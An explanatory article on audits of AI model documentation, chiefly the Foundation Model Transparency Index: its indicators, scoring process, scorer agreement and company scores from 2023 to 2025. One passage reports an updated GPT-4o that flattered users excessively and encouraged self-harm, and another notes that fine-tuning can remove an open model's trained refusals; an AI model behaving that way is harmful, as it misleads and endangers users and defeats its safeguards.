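# Transparency indices and systematic audits of open model documentation

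## What is published with an open model, and what an audit of it can measure

Transparency indices and documentation audits score or count what AI developers publish about their models. Most of them cover foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used by others as the base for many applications. A company that releases such a model usually publishes documents describing the model's purpose, its test results, and perhaps its risks. Studies of these documents are especially relevant to models that anyone can download and alter, because the developer has little control over those models after release.

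### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model on a private computer and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places both partway along a scale from closed to open release. At the closed end, a company keeps a model for its own use or lets customers reach it only through an online service. At the open end, it releases the weights, data and code with no restriction on use. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, falls just short of the open end because its licence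 limits what people may do with it.

"Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has issued a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, provided it describes them in detail. Popular accounts sometimes overstate this requirement. For example, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) lists the training data itself as a key element. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*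 reports that when volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed and Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed, but it warns that these results are not certifications.

Most models loosely called open are open-weight only. In comparing open-weight and open source models, the Open Source Initiative points out that outsiders cannot trace where a bias entered without the training code or saved copies from partway through training. Safety researchers can learn a good deal about how a model behaves by experimenting with its weights, but the weights give them no practical way to establish which texts the developer removed before training or what its testers found before release. For that, they depend on what the developer has written.

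### The documents in a release

The first document most people see is the model card, a short description of a model's uses, tests, limits and risks that is published with the model. Its main readers are engineers choosing a model to build on. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, argue that practitioners increasingly prefer cards to papers and technical reports because cards are brief and easy to update, and because many popular models have no paper. (Two of the eight authors worked at Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models and their cards.) In its *Model Card Guidebook*, Hugging Face says that a single card, a page or two long, should serve developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and the people a model affects, but it acknowledges that this is difficult.

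A technical report is the longer paper in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Researchers read it to reproduce or criticise the results, and rival developers read it for methods. An auditor would also expect it to contain the details of any risk evaluation, which tests whether a model does or enables harm rather than how capable it is. Developers don't use these labels consistently. OpenAI called the paper it released with its open-weight gpt-oss models a "model card", so anyone collecting "model cards" for a study has to decide whether to include the repository page, the paper, or both.

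Lawyers and product managers read the licence, which sets the terms on which others may use, change and redistribute the model. Many developers pick Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences written for ordinary software. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that these licences suit AI models badly because they grant broad rights and do not allow for restrictions on use.

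Such restrictions belong in an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses of a model that its developer permits and forbids. A company planning a product reads it to find out whether the product is allowed. Meta builds its policy into the Llama licence. Google published a separate policy for its Gemma models and referred to it in their cards. Alibaba posted a usage policy for its Qwen models on a website and released the models mostly under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues doubt that a separate policy binds anyone, since the user may never have agreed to it and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users can reach only through a link. In counting the models that had a policy, they included Gemma's but left out Qwen's, because Qwen's cards and licensing terms do not mention it. Another researcher could reasonably have counted Qwen's policy, which would have made Alibaba look more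 forthcoming on the same evidence.

Some developers also publish a separate safety paper, read mostly by safety researchers and government testing bodies. For an open-weight model, the natural subject of such a paper is what happens after someone tampers with the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models adversarially, as an attacker might, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

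### From a research proposal to a README file

Researchers discovered only after commercial face-analysis systems were in use that the systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. The model card began as a remedy for this failure. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mainly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model carry a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The proposal centred on test results, which developers were to break down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. One of the paper's two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. The breakdown showed that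 when the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group.

Risk had a smaller place. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers name possible harms under ethical considerations, along with who might suffer them and how likely and how large they were. Developers were also to list their mitigations, the measures they had taken to reduce a model's risks. Those who could not determine the risks should write that they had considered them but that they remained unknown. Both sample cards described models with one narrow task, for which a developer can more or less foresee the users and the mistakes. A foundation model has no single task, which makes the same questions much harder to answer well.

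Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in their proposal that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where the card took its present form. Each model there has a repository, a folder of files, and the card is the file named README.md. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a metadata header at the top of this file, written in the YAML format, with fields such as language, licence, training datasets and the base model that the developer fine-tuned. The website uses these fields to filter searches, display the licence and link related models. The rest of the card is prose. None of the header fields described in *Model Cards* is for risks or mitigations. The closest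 is a tag that puts a warning in front of models unsuitable for some audiences. A program can therefore easily collect licences from thousands of cards, but to find what developers wrote about risk it has to search the prose, usually by keyword.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* includes a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and suggests that someone who understands the social effects of technology, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, write the parts on bias and risk. It labels a further section, on tests for harms such as violence and threats to child safety, "optional". Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells developers that they don't have to publish a card at all, or fill in every section if they do. Other standards are barely stricter. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how complete an open release is, requires the card to have an open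 licence but says only that it "should" cover risks and mitigations.

In a survey of eight people for Hugging Face's *User Studies*, the risk section ranked as the most challenging to write and second among the sections that readers look at first. The sample was very small and included only two machine-learning engineers, so the ranking may not hold for engineers in general. Hugging Face responded with a tool that offers ready-made text for the section, chosen by type of model. This probably helped people who would otherwise have left the section blank. Because of the tool, however, an auditor who finds the section filled in cannot assume that the developer examined the model.

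### Openness, transparency, safety practice and safety

Openness, transparency, safety practice and safety can vary independently, but discussions of open models often conflate them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are publicly available, and a company transparent if it tells the public a significant amount about its practices. The article is by the team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which scores AI companies on what they disclose. Safety practice is what the developer actually did about risk, such as filtering data, running tests or delaying releases. Safety is a matter of how the model behaves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction.

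Suppose an invented company, Marram, releases a model called Marram-40B. It posts the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, so the release does very well on openness. The model card has a long table of mathematics and coding scores, a sample of code, and one sentence warning that the model may produce harmful content. There is no technical report, so Marram does badly on transparency about risk. Its engineers spent two months removing texts on dangerous pathogens from the training data. They also paid outside testers to try to extract weapon instructions, then fixed most of what the testers found. This was respectable safety practice, but nobody outside the company knows about it. As for safety, the model refuses nearly all harmful requests as downloaded, but a copy refuses almost none after a stranger spends an afternoon fine-tuning it.

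An auditor who read Marram's documents would rightly give it a low mark for disclosure, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the company had done no testing. If Marram then published a forty-page account of its tests, its mark would rise sharply even though the model had not changed. It could also gain marks for candour by admitting that it never tested for some serious risk, which would be useful to know but would not reassure anyone about that risk.

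A documentation score is evidence of safety practice only if developers who did the work generally write it up, and those who describe work really did it. The first assumption is plausible because good test results are flattering, but a company may also keep quiet for legal or commercial reasons. The second is easier to doubt. Chae and colleagues concede that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but reply that this is harder if a developer's model card, use policy and licence must all agree. Their reply seems weak, because neither a licence nor a use policy contains test results that a reader could check the card against. Independent audits and benchmarks, which they also suggest, would help more.

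A model could fully meet the Open Source Initiative's AI definition, a strict standard of openness, even if its developer had never run a risk evaluation. The Initiative states that the definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, which it regards as a separate conversation.

### Why documents matter more once the weights are public

A company that runs its model as an online service can correct mistakes after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. A repository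 can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and other sites, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how others use it. The operator of a closed service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and block dangerous requests with filters that sit outside the model. Developers can ship similar filters with open weights, but as Casper and colleagues note, users can easily switch them off and can fine-tune away the refusals trained into the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

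Documentation still matters when a model's weights are public. Outsiders can test the model themselves, which is a real advantage over closed models, but testing is costly, and most companies that build on an open model will not repeat the developer's risk evaluations. Some questions also cannot be settled from the weights. For example, researchers disagree about how well filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Several groups have had success with biological topics, while one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues found these cases hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation it used for filtering.

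Model cards help conscientious downstream developers, but they will not stop someone who intends to misuse a model. Downstream developers inherit the model's flaws and need to know, for instance, whether its good behaviour depended on a filter that is missing from the download, or whether anyone checked what fine-tuning does to it. They may never see the original card, because others modify and re-release open models many times, and documentation gets lost or goes out of date along the way.

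### Four kinds of study

Researchers have audited this material in four ways. Company indices apply the same list of questions to every developer. The main example is the Index, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents as a measure of AI companies, not of their technology. Content analyses sort or count the contents of many documents using fixed categories. Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, and Chae and colleagues analyzed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models. In close readings, researchers examine the reports on a few leading models in detail. For panel grades, experts weigh the evidence on each company and grade its safety practice directly, though much of that evidence is again what the company has chosen to publish. None of these methods involves running the model to see how it behaves.

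## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Index, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes it. Editions appeared in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The 2025 edition took about a year. Wan and colleagues wrote the indicators, chose the companies, gathered and scored each company's disclosures, and then reviewed the scores with the companies.

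### The 100 indicators

Each indicator has a name, a short question, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer. A company gets one point or none for each indicator, and its score is the total. The indicators are grouped into three domains, which together cover a model from its ingredients to its use.

| Domain | Subdomains and number of indicators |
|---|---|
| Upstream (34): what went into building the model | Data Acquisition 12, Data Processing 3, Data Properties 5, Compute 9, Methods 3, Other Resources 2 |
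| Model (30): the model itself and its release | Model Information 4, Model Access 4, Capabilities 4, Risks 5, Model Mitigations 5, Release 8 |
| Downstream (36): how people use the model and what follows | Usage Data 5, Impact 7, Post-deployment Monitoring 7, Model Behavior Policy 4, Downstream Mitigations 5, Acceptable Use Policy 5, Accountability 3 |

All points count equally, so the number of indicators on a subject determines its weight. Data Acquisition can contribute twelve points to a score, while Risks and Model Mitigations together can contribute ten. A company could therefore in principle score 90 without earning any points for Risks or Model Mitigations, although some indicators elsewhere also bear on safety. For example, one in Release covers risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a company would restrict a model or not release it.

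Outside researchers and the Index's advisory board reviewed the draft indicators in spring 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the board has five members from computer science, law, economics and political philosophy, and also advises on how to compute and present the scores.

### Choosing companies and flagship models

In April 2025, the team contacted 23 developers of prominent models, chosen for some variety in country, type of business and type of model. Seven agreed to report on themselves, half as many as in 2024. The team also scored six that had not agreed, because it considered them too important to omit: Anthropic and xAI as leaders in capability, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the main Chinese developers, Mistral for Europe, and Midjourney for image models. The remaining ten received no score.

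The Index excludes non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of businesses. It therefore does not cover the developers of some of the most fully open models, such as OLMo and Pythia, which both come from non-profit groups and passed the Open Source Initiative's trial of its AI definition.

Each company is represented by one flagship model, its most important as of May 2025. Participating companies chose theirs in consultation with the index team, considering the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Of the thirteen flagships listed by Stanford CRFM (2025), eight are closed and five are open-weight: AI21 Labs' Jamba-1.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Meta's Llama 4.

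The Index scores each company on one flagship model, so a company's open models may not affect its score. The team scored Google on Gemini 2.5 and not on its open-weight Gemma models. Mistral's flagship was the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025, which moved the company into the closed group. The Index's comparisons of "open" and "closed" developers therefore group companies by how they released a single model.

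### Company-prepared and team-prepared reports

The seven participating companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and the business software firm Writer) had four weeks to answer all 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request. They could include information they had never published, which the report then made public.

For the other six companies, the team searched websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings for answers. It accepted only material from the companies themselves, not press coverage. A Chinese-speaking team member did an additional search for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

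A report prepared by the index's team consists largely of quotations and links. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, answers the question about the model's cost with two published figures: $5.576 million for training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, and $294,000 for R1. The scorers did not award the point because both figures covered only computing costs. DeepSeek had been fairly open about its spending by industry standards, but scoring is yes-or-no, so a partial answer earns no credit.

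### The search agent

The team also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for disclosures by the same six companies. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches of the company's own sites and its Hugging Face and GitHub pages, and could read PDFs it found there. It returned the evidence, a list of what was missing, and a suggested score with reasons. The team used the evidence but decided every published score itself.

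Team members then compared the agent's findings with their own. On average, the agent found additional information for 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found for 8. The agent's additions outnumbered its misses for five of the six companies, and for Alibaba there were 16 of each. Extra information does not always earn a point, so these counts overstate the possible effect on scores.

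The agent did best on downstream questions, where it added information for nearly nine indicators per company. Those facts tend to be scattered across many policy and help pages. On upstream questions it added almost nothing and missed about three indicators per company, probably because the answers are deep in a few long technical documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so an expert still had to check everything.

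The human searchers thus missed something on about one indicator in eight. The team probably also missed public disclosures in 2023, when it relied on human searching for every company, although the companies could point these out before publication.

### First scores, responses and final scores

Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators required 1,300 decisions. Two team members made each decision independently and discussed any differences until they agreed. The team then sent every company, including those that had declined to take part, a report with its scores and a justification for each.

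Companies had a week for a first reply, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A few changes came from the team's efforts to apply its criteria consistently across companies.

It is unclear which companies the average of 9.71 covers, but it may be only the seven that prepared their own reports. Scores are whole numbers, and thirteen whole-number changes cannot average 9.71, but seven that add up to 68 can. Either way, a gain of about ten points is large relative to the average final score of 40.69, so the response phase substantially affects the results. After that phase, the team finalized the scores and sent each company its report for a last check before publication.

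### One indicator applied to Meta and IBM

To earn the point for the "Risks evaluation" indicator, for example, a developer must have tested the model for risks before release and disclosed the results at release. The notes require "precise quantifications of the model's behavior" for most of the risks that the developer listed under the previous indicator, "Risks taxonomy". The example answer covers five risks, including misinformation and bioweapons design. For each, it reports the share of attempts that produced harmful output on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

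Meta did not get the point for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that the company answered with a passage from its general risk policy. The passage describes how Meta assesses the risk that remains after mitigation, how staff review the assessment, and how a leadership team approves the release or asks for more work. The scorers objected that the passage contained no results. They also could not tell whether the assessments addressed the risks Meta had listed, or whether they produced any numbers.

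Meta had received the point for "Risks taxonomy", where it quoted the Llama 4 model card. The card names three areas of special concern: chemical, biological and similar weapons; child safety; and cyberattacks. It describes testing in all three. For cyberattacks, it also concludes that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophe, but it gives no figures. Meta would therefore probably have failed "Risks evaluation" even if it had quoted the card there too. Withholding that point seems right under the rule, though Meta may have done a good deal of testing.

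IBM did earn the point. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company lists seven risks, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information, and gives a score for each on AttaQ, a set of hostile questions. The scores range from 0.81 to 0.87 (higher is better). IBM's answer has almost the same form as the example answer, and the scorers justified the point in one sentence, saying that IBM disclosed results for each risk.

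The justification does not mention that IBM's figures are labelled Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, while the flagship under assessment was Granite 3.3. The figures may be a fair guide to the later model, but they are not evidence that IBM tested it. IBM's list of risks also has no separate entry for weapons or cyberattacks, which Meta gave special attention. Under the rule, each company is scored against its own list, so a company that lists risks with an existing benchmark has an easier task than one that lists risks that are difficult to measure.

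Scorers must also judge whether a company qualifies for the exceptions in an indicator's notes. A company earns the "Mitigations efficacy" point by reporting risk results from before and after it applied its mitigations, or by reporting that it "does not mitigate risk in this way". IBM replied that it had not measured risk before mitigation because the model could not yet follow instructions and was unsuitable for the usual tests. The scorers accepted this under the exception, which was generous because IBM had stated two questions earlier that it reduced safety risks through fine-tuning. IBM gave the same reply for the next indicator, on whether outsiders could reproduce such an evaluation, but the scorers refused the point because the exception there covers only companies that do not mitigate risk at all.

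### How closely the scorers agreed

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and disagreed on 138. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each scorer awarded points at random to about a third of the indicators, they would still agree more than half the time, mostly on indicators where neither awarded a point.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It is 0 when scorers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Let A be the observed agreement, C the agreement expected by chance, and p the share of decisions in which a scorer awards the point. If both scorers award points at the same rate, they will both award a point by chance with probability p² and both refuse it with probability (1 − p)². Then:

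C = p² + (1 − p)²

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Wan and colleagues publish the agreement rate but neither kappa nor the share of points awarded in the first round. The final share was about 41%. Subtracting the average gain of 9.71 points puts the first-round share at about 31%, or somewhat higher if the gain applied to only some companies. These two figures serve as reasonable limits:

| Share of points awarded (p) | Chance agreement (C) | Cohen's kappa (κ) |
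|---|---|---|
| 31% | 57% | 0.75 |
| 41% | 52% | 0.78 |

Assuming that both scorers award points at the same rate has little effect on kappa. Their rates can differ by at most 10.6 percentage points, because they disagreed on 10.6% of scores, and a gap that large would change kappa by less than 0.01. Using one rate for all companies has a larger effect. IBM's final score was 95 and xAI's was 14, and scorers who expect nearly all ones or nearly all zeros will often agree without reading carefully. Calculating chance agreement for each company from its final score and then averaging gives 62% chance agreement and a kappa of about 0.72.

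Raw agreement was 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68 and 0.70, if the final average scores stand in for p, the probability that a rater awards a point. By the usual rules of thumb, these values indicate good but not near-perfect agreement, and they suggest a slight improvement.

In 2025 the scorers initially disagreed on between ten and eleven indicators per company. They settled these disagreements through discussion, but another pair of scorers might have settled some differently, so a gap of two or three points between companies means little. Kappa measures only how consistently the scorers agreed, so it would not reveal a mistake they both made or a disclosure missing from the report they both read.

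### What changed between editions

In 2023 the team gathered public information on ten companies, used it to score them, and let them contest the results. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* announced that the scores, scoring protocol, and justifications would be public, and later editions have published them too.

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators but required companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. Companies could earn points for information they had never published, and on average they released something new on 16.6 indicators. The reports marked which disclosures were new. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, the entry for data size gives 2.5 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the "New disclosure?" field is marked "No". A 2023 score therefore reflects what a company had already made public, while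 a 2024 score also reflects what it was willing to release when asked. The 2025 edition uses both approaches, depending on who prepared the report.

The team also replaced or revised most of the indicators for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of older ones, and 9 are unchanged. The new indicators cover topics such as synthetic training data, whistleblower protection and the company's internal organisation.

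The team made several indicators stricter because it had been awarding points for answers of little use. The old rule on capabilities gave a company the point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so phrases as broad as "text generation" could qualify. The new rule requires "a list of capabilities that were *specifically optimized* for during post-training", the later phase in which a developer shapes a trained model's behaviour.

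Scorers still had some latitude under the stricter wording. Meta earned the new point with documentation stating that Llama 4 was optimised for coding, tool use and several other tasks, although the passages it quoted do not mention post-training. The standard for reproducible tests also became stricter, and developers now have to release open-source code and prompts that let others repeat the tests.

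Other changes made points easier to earn. Where companies had disclosed nothing about their data sources, the team now asked only for the five largest sources of each type. It also began awarding points to companies that lacked a piece of information, if they said so and named who held it. For instance, a developer that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, but it can earn the point by naming the cloud provider that does. The revisions therefore affect scores differently from one indicator to another, and only the nine unchanged indicators can be compared directly across all three editions.

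## How open-weight developers scored from 2023 to 2025

The latest edition of the Index is still the one from December 2025. Some press stories from 2026 read as if there were a newer one, but they use the same scores. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported in April that the average score had dropped from 58 to 40, taking the figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual survey of the whole field. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the same drop in October. Wan and colleagues added a little to the confusion by publishing their paper on the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026.

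The table covers the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition and includes any earlier scores they have. The flagship models and the "open" and "closed" labels are as of 2025.

| Company | Flagship in 2025 | Weights | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | open | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | closed | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | open | 25 | 75 | 66 |
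| Anthropic | Claude 4 | closed | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | closed | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | closed | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | closed | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | open | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | open | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | open | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | closed | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | closed | – | – | 14 |
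| xAI | Grok 3 | closed | – | – | 14 |
| *Average of all companies in that edition* | | | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 totals for Meta (31 and 28) and for Anthropic (46 and 43). The table uses 31 and 46 because only those figures make the thirteen totals add up to 529, which gives the published average of 40.69. Some summaries truncate this average to 40, and others round it to 41.

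### The fall in the average

The average fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The five companies that dropped out after the 2024 edition had averaged about 63. One of them, a developer with an open flagship model, had that year's top score of 85. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

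Mistral, which had switched from an open flagship model to a closed one, accounts for much of that smaller fall. The average for the other eight companies fell slightly, from 55.4 to 53.1, and Stanford University (2025) pointed out that the criteria had also changed. The averages therefore give little support to the idea that the whole industry became much more secretive in 2025. Some companies' scores did change a great deal. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

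### Meta

*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025) scored ten companies, and Meta ranked first with 54. Meta's score rose to 60 in 2024, then fell to 31 in 2025, placing it ninth of thirteen. It lost points in all three domains, with drops of 8 in upstream, 13 in model and 8 in downstream. Meta prepared its own report in both 2024 and 2025, so a poor search by the index team cannot explain the drop.

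One cause is that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Llama 2, its flagship in 2024, had a long one that earned Meta some of its points. For the indicator on permitted and prohibited model behaviour, for example, Meta could quote a passage that sorted unwanted outputs into criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Wan and colleagues found no comparable statement for Llama 4 in any document. They also record that Meta lost points on the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data, all of which a technical report normally covers.

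Meta also gave less detail than before in other areas. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip, the H100, and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. Readers can't calculate the number of chips from this, because the same total could come from a large cluster running briefly or a smaller one running for months. Meta still published the size of its training data and an estimate of the greenhouse gases from training (1,999 tonnes), which none of the other large American technology companies in the Index did for their flagships.

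A technical report would probably not have brought Meta's score back to 60. Meta earned none of the five points for usage data and one of the seven for impact, and technical reports seldom cover how many people use a model or for what. Meta also had the lowest score of the thirteen companies on its acceptable use policy, two points out of five. Some of the fall in Meta's score must come from the stricter and newer questions, though Anthropic, Google and Amazon faced the same questions and lost six points or fewer.

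According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. Meta denied it. The Index's "Train-test overlap" indicator awards a point to developers that measure how much of their test material was also in the training data and publish the result. No developer, including Meta, earned the point, so outsiders had no published measurement with which to check the allegation or the denial.

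### Mistral

Mistral's score fell further than any other company's, from 55 to 18, but the first score is for the open-weight Mistral 7B and the second is for the closed Medium 3. Wan and colleagues list this switch among their examples of companies disclosing less. That is partly fair because the index has an indicator for open weights, but that indicator accounts for only one point of the 37-point drop.

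Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points to zero. It disclosed nothing that satisfied the scorers about its data, hardware or costs, and it did not name the company whose computers it trained on, which nine of the thirteen companies did. It lost the other 22 points in the model and downstream domains. Over the same period, Mistral stopped preparing its own report, so the team had to rely on public information. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and the rest averaged 25. Mistral's flagship model, the questions and who prepared the report all changed at once, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the drop.

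Mistral continued to release open-weight models in 2025, but the Index did not score their documentation, so Mistral's score of 18 is not evidence about open-weight documentation.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The two Chinese developers entered the Index in 2025 with 32 and 26 points. Neither prepared its own report, but DeepSeek gave feedback on the report the Index team wrote for it.

Alibaba and DeepSeek have the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, and no other pair of companies agrees more often. Alibaba earned only three points that DeepSeek did not: one for explaining how it numbers and retires versions of its models, and two for protections for outside developers and business customers. Given the two totals, DeepSeek must have earned nine that Alibaba did not. The 88 matching results are therefore mostly shared omissions, with 65 points that neither company earned and 23 that both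 did.

If points were awarded at random, two companies with these totals would agree on about 59 indicators (0.26 × 0.32 + 0.74 × 0.68 = 0.59). The actual figure is much higher, but any two low scorers will tend to agree more than chance predicts, because some points are easy for everyone and others are hard for nearly everyone. Alibaba agrees with xAI on 84 indicators, and xAI agrees with Midjourney, which makes images, on 88. The high agreement may therefore not reflect a shared approach to disclosure among Chinese developers.

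DeepSeek earned four of nine points on computing, and only IBM and Writer earned more. It disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, that it owned the hardware, and how it divided computing power internally. But in the downstream category, it scored nothing for usage data, impact, monitoring after release, or helping others make the model safe to use. DeepSeek therefore published a fair amount for researchers interested in how it trained R1, but very little for companies that want to put R1 into a product.

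DeepSeek received zeros on some indicators despite disclosing partial information. Stanford CRFM quotes its statements that R1's base model was trained on web pages and e-books, and that the company uses public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties, but the scorers gave no point for "Data acquisition methods". Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their searches may have missed material from Chinese companies, even with an extra search in Chinese, and that some questions may be designed around Western institutions. A Chinese company may answer to its government through arrangements that the indicators do not describe. This mismatch could have lowered DeepSeek's and Alibaba's downstream scores, but it does little to explain why Alibaba earned only two of twelve points for its data sources.

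### IBM

IBM's score of 95 out of 100 is the highest in any edition. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, 28 of the 30 model points and 33 of the 36 downstream points. The two model points it missed were for train-test overlap and for a test of its mitigations that outsiders could repeat, and no company earned either.

IBM earned six points that no other company did. Three were for naming the sources of its licensed data, releasing code to train and run its model, and publishing a risk evaluation that others could reproduce. The other three concern the make-up of the training data. Besides the data's size, the Index covers its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to rebuild it. IBM earned all four of these points, Writer earned one, and the other eleven companies earned none.

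IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for the later stages of training. Only Writer gave a comparable figure. Granite is small and cheap by industry standards, which probably made it easier for IBM to be open. Wan and colleagues note that companies are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Google, for example, refused to publish its training compute, arguing that competitors could combine it with other details to reconstruct its methods.

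IBM's score also reflects how well it filled in the questionnaire. Nearly all of its answers follow the format of the team's examples, so they contain the elements that the scorers were looking for. A company with equally good documentation that took less care over its answers would have scored lower. Still, good formatting could not replace most of the underlying material, such as a breakdown of costs or working training code.

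### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, had the most uneven record. Its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 75 in 2024, when roughly half of its points came from new information it released for the Index. In 2025 its score fell to 66, including 19 points it gained in the response phase.

AI21's flagship in 2023 and 2024 was Jurassic-2, which customers could use only through an online service. Its 2025 flagship, Jamba-1.6, is open-weight. AI21 moved in the opposite direction to Mistral, but disclosed less on several points. For Jurassic-2, it had disclosed a data size of 1.2 trillion tokens, total training computation of 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. It published none of these figures for Jamba. It also replaced an exact count of its chips with "about 1,500 processors" and an approximate split between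 two manufacturers.

AI21 earned eleven of the twelve points for disclosing how it acquired its data but none of the five for disclosing what the data contained.

### Whether open developers disclose more

"Openness correlates with—but isn't sufficient for—transparency" is how Stanford CRFM puts the finding. The correlation rests on two averages:

Open: (95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) / 5 = 250 / 5 = 50.0

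Closed: (72 + 46 + 41 + 39 + 35 + 18 + 14 + 14) / 8 = 279 / 8 = 34.9

The five open developers averaged 50 points, 15 more than the closed developers, but none of them scored close to 50. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 80.5, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 29.7, which is below the closed average. Because the group is so small, IBM's score of 95 accounts for 19 of the 50 points. If IBM had scored 32, as DeepSeek did, the open average would have been 37.4 and the gap would have nearly disappeared.

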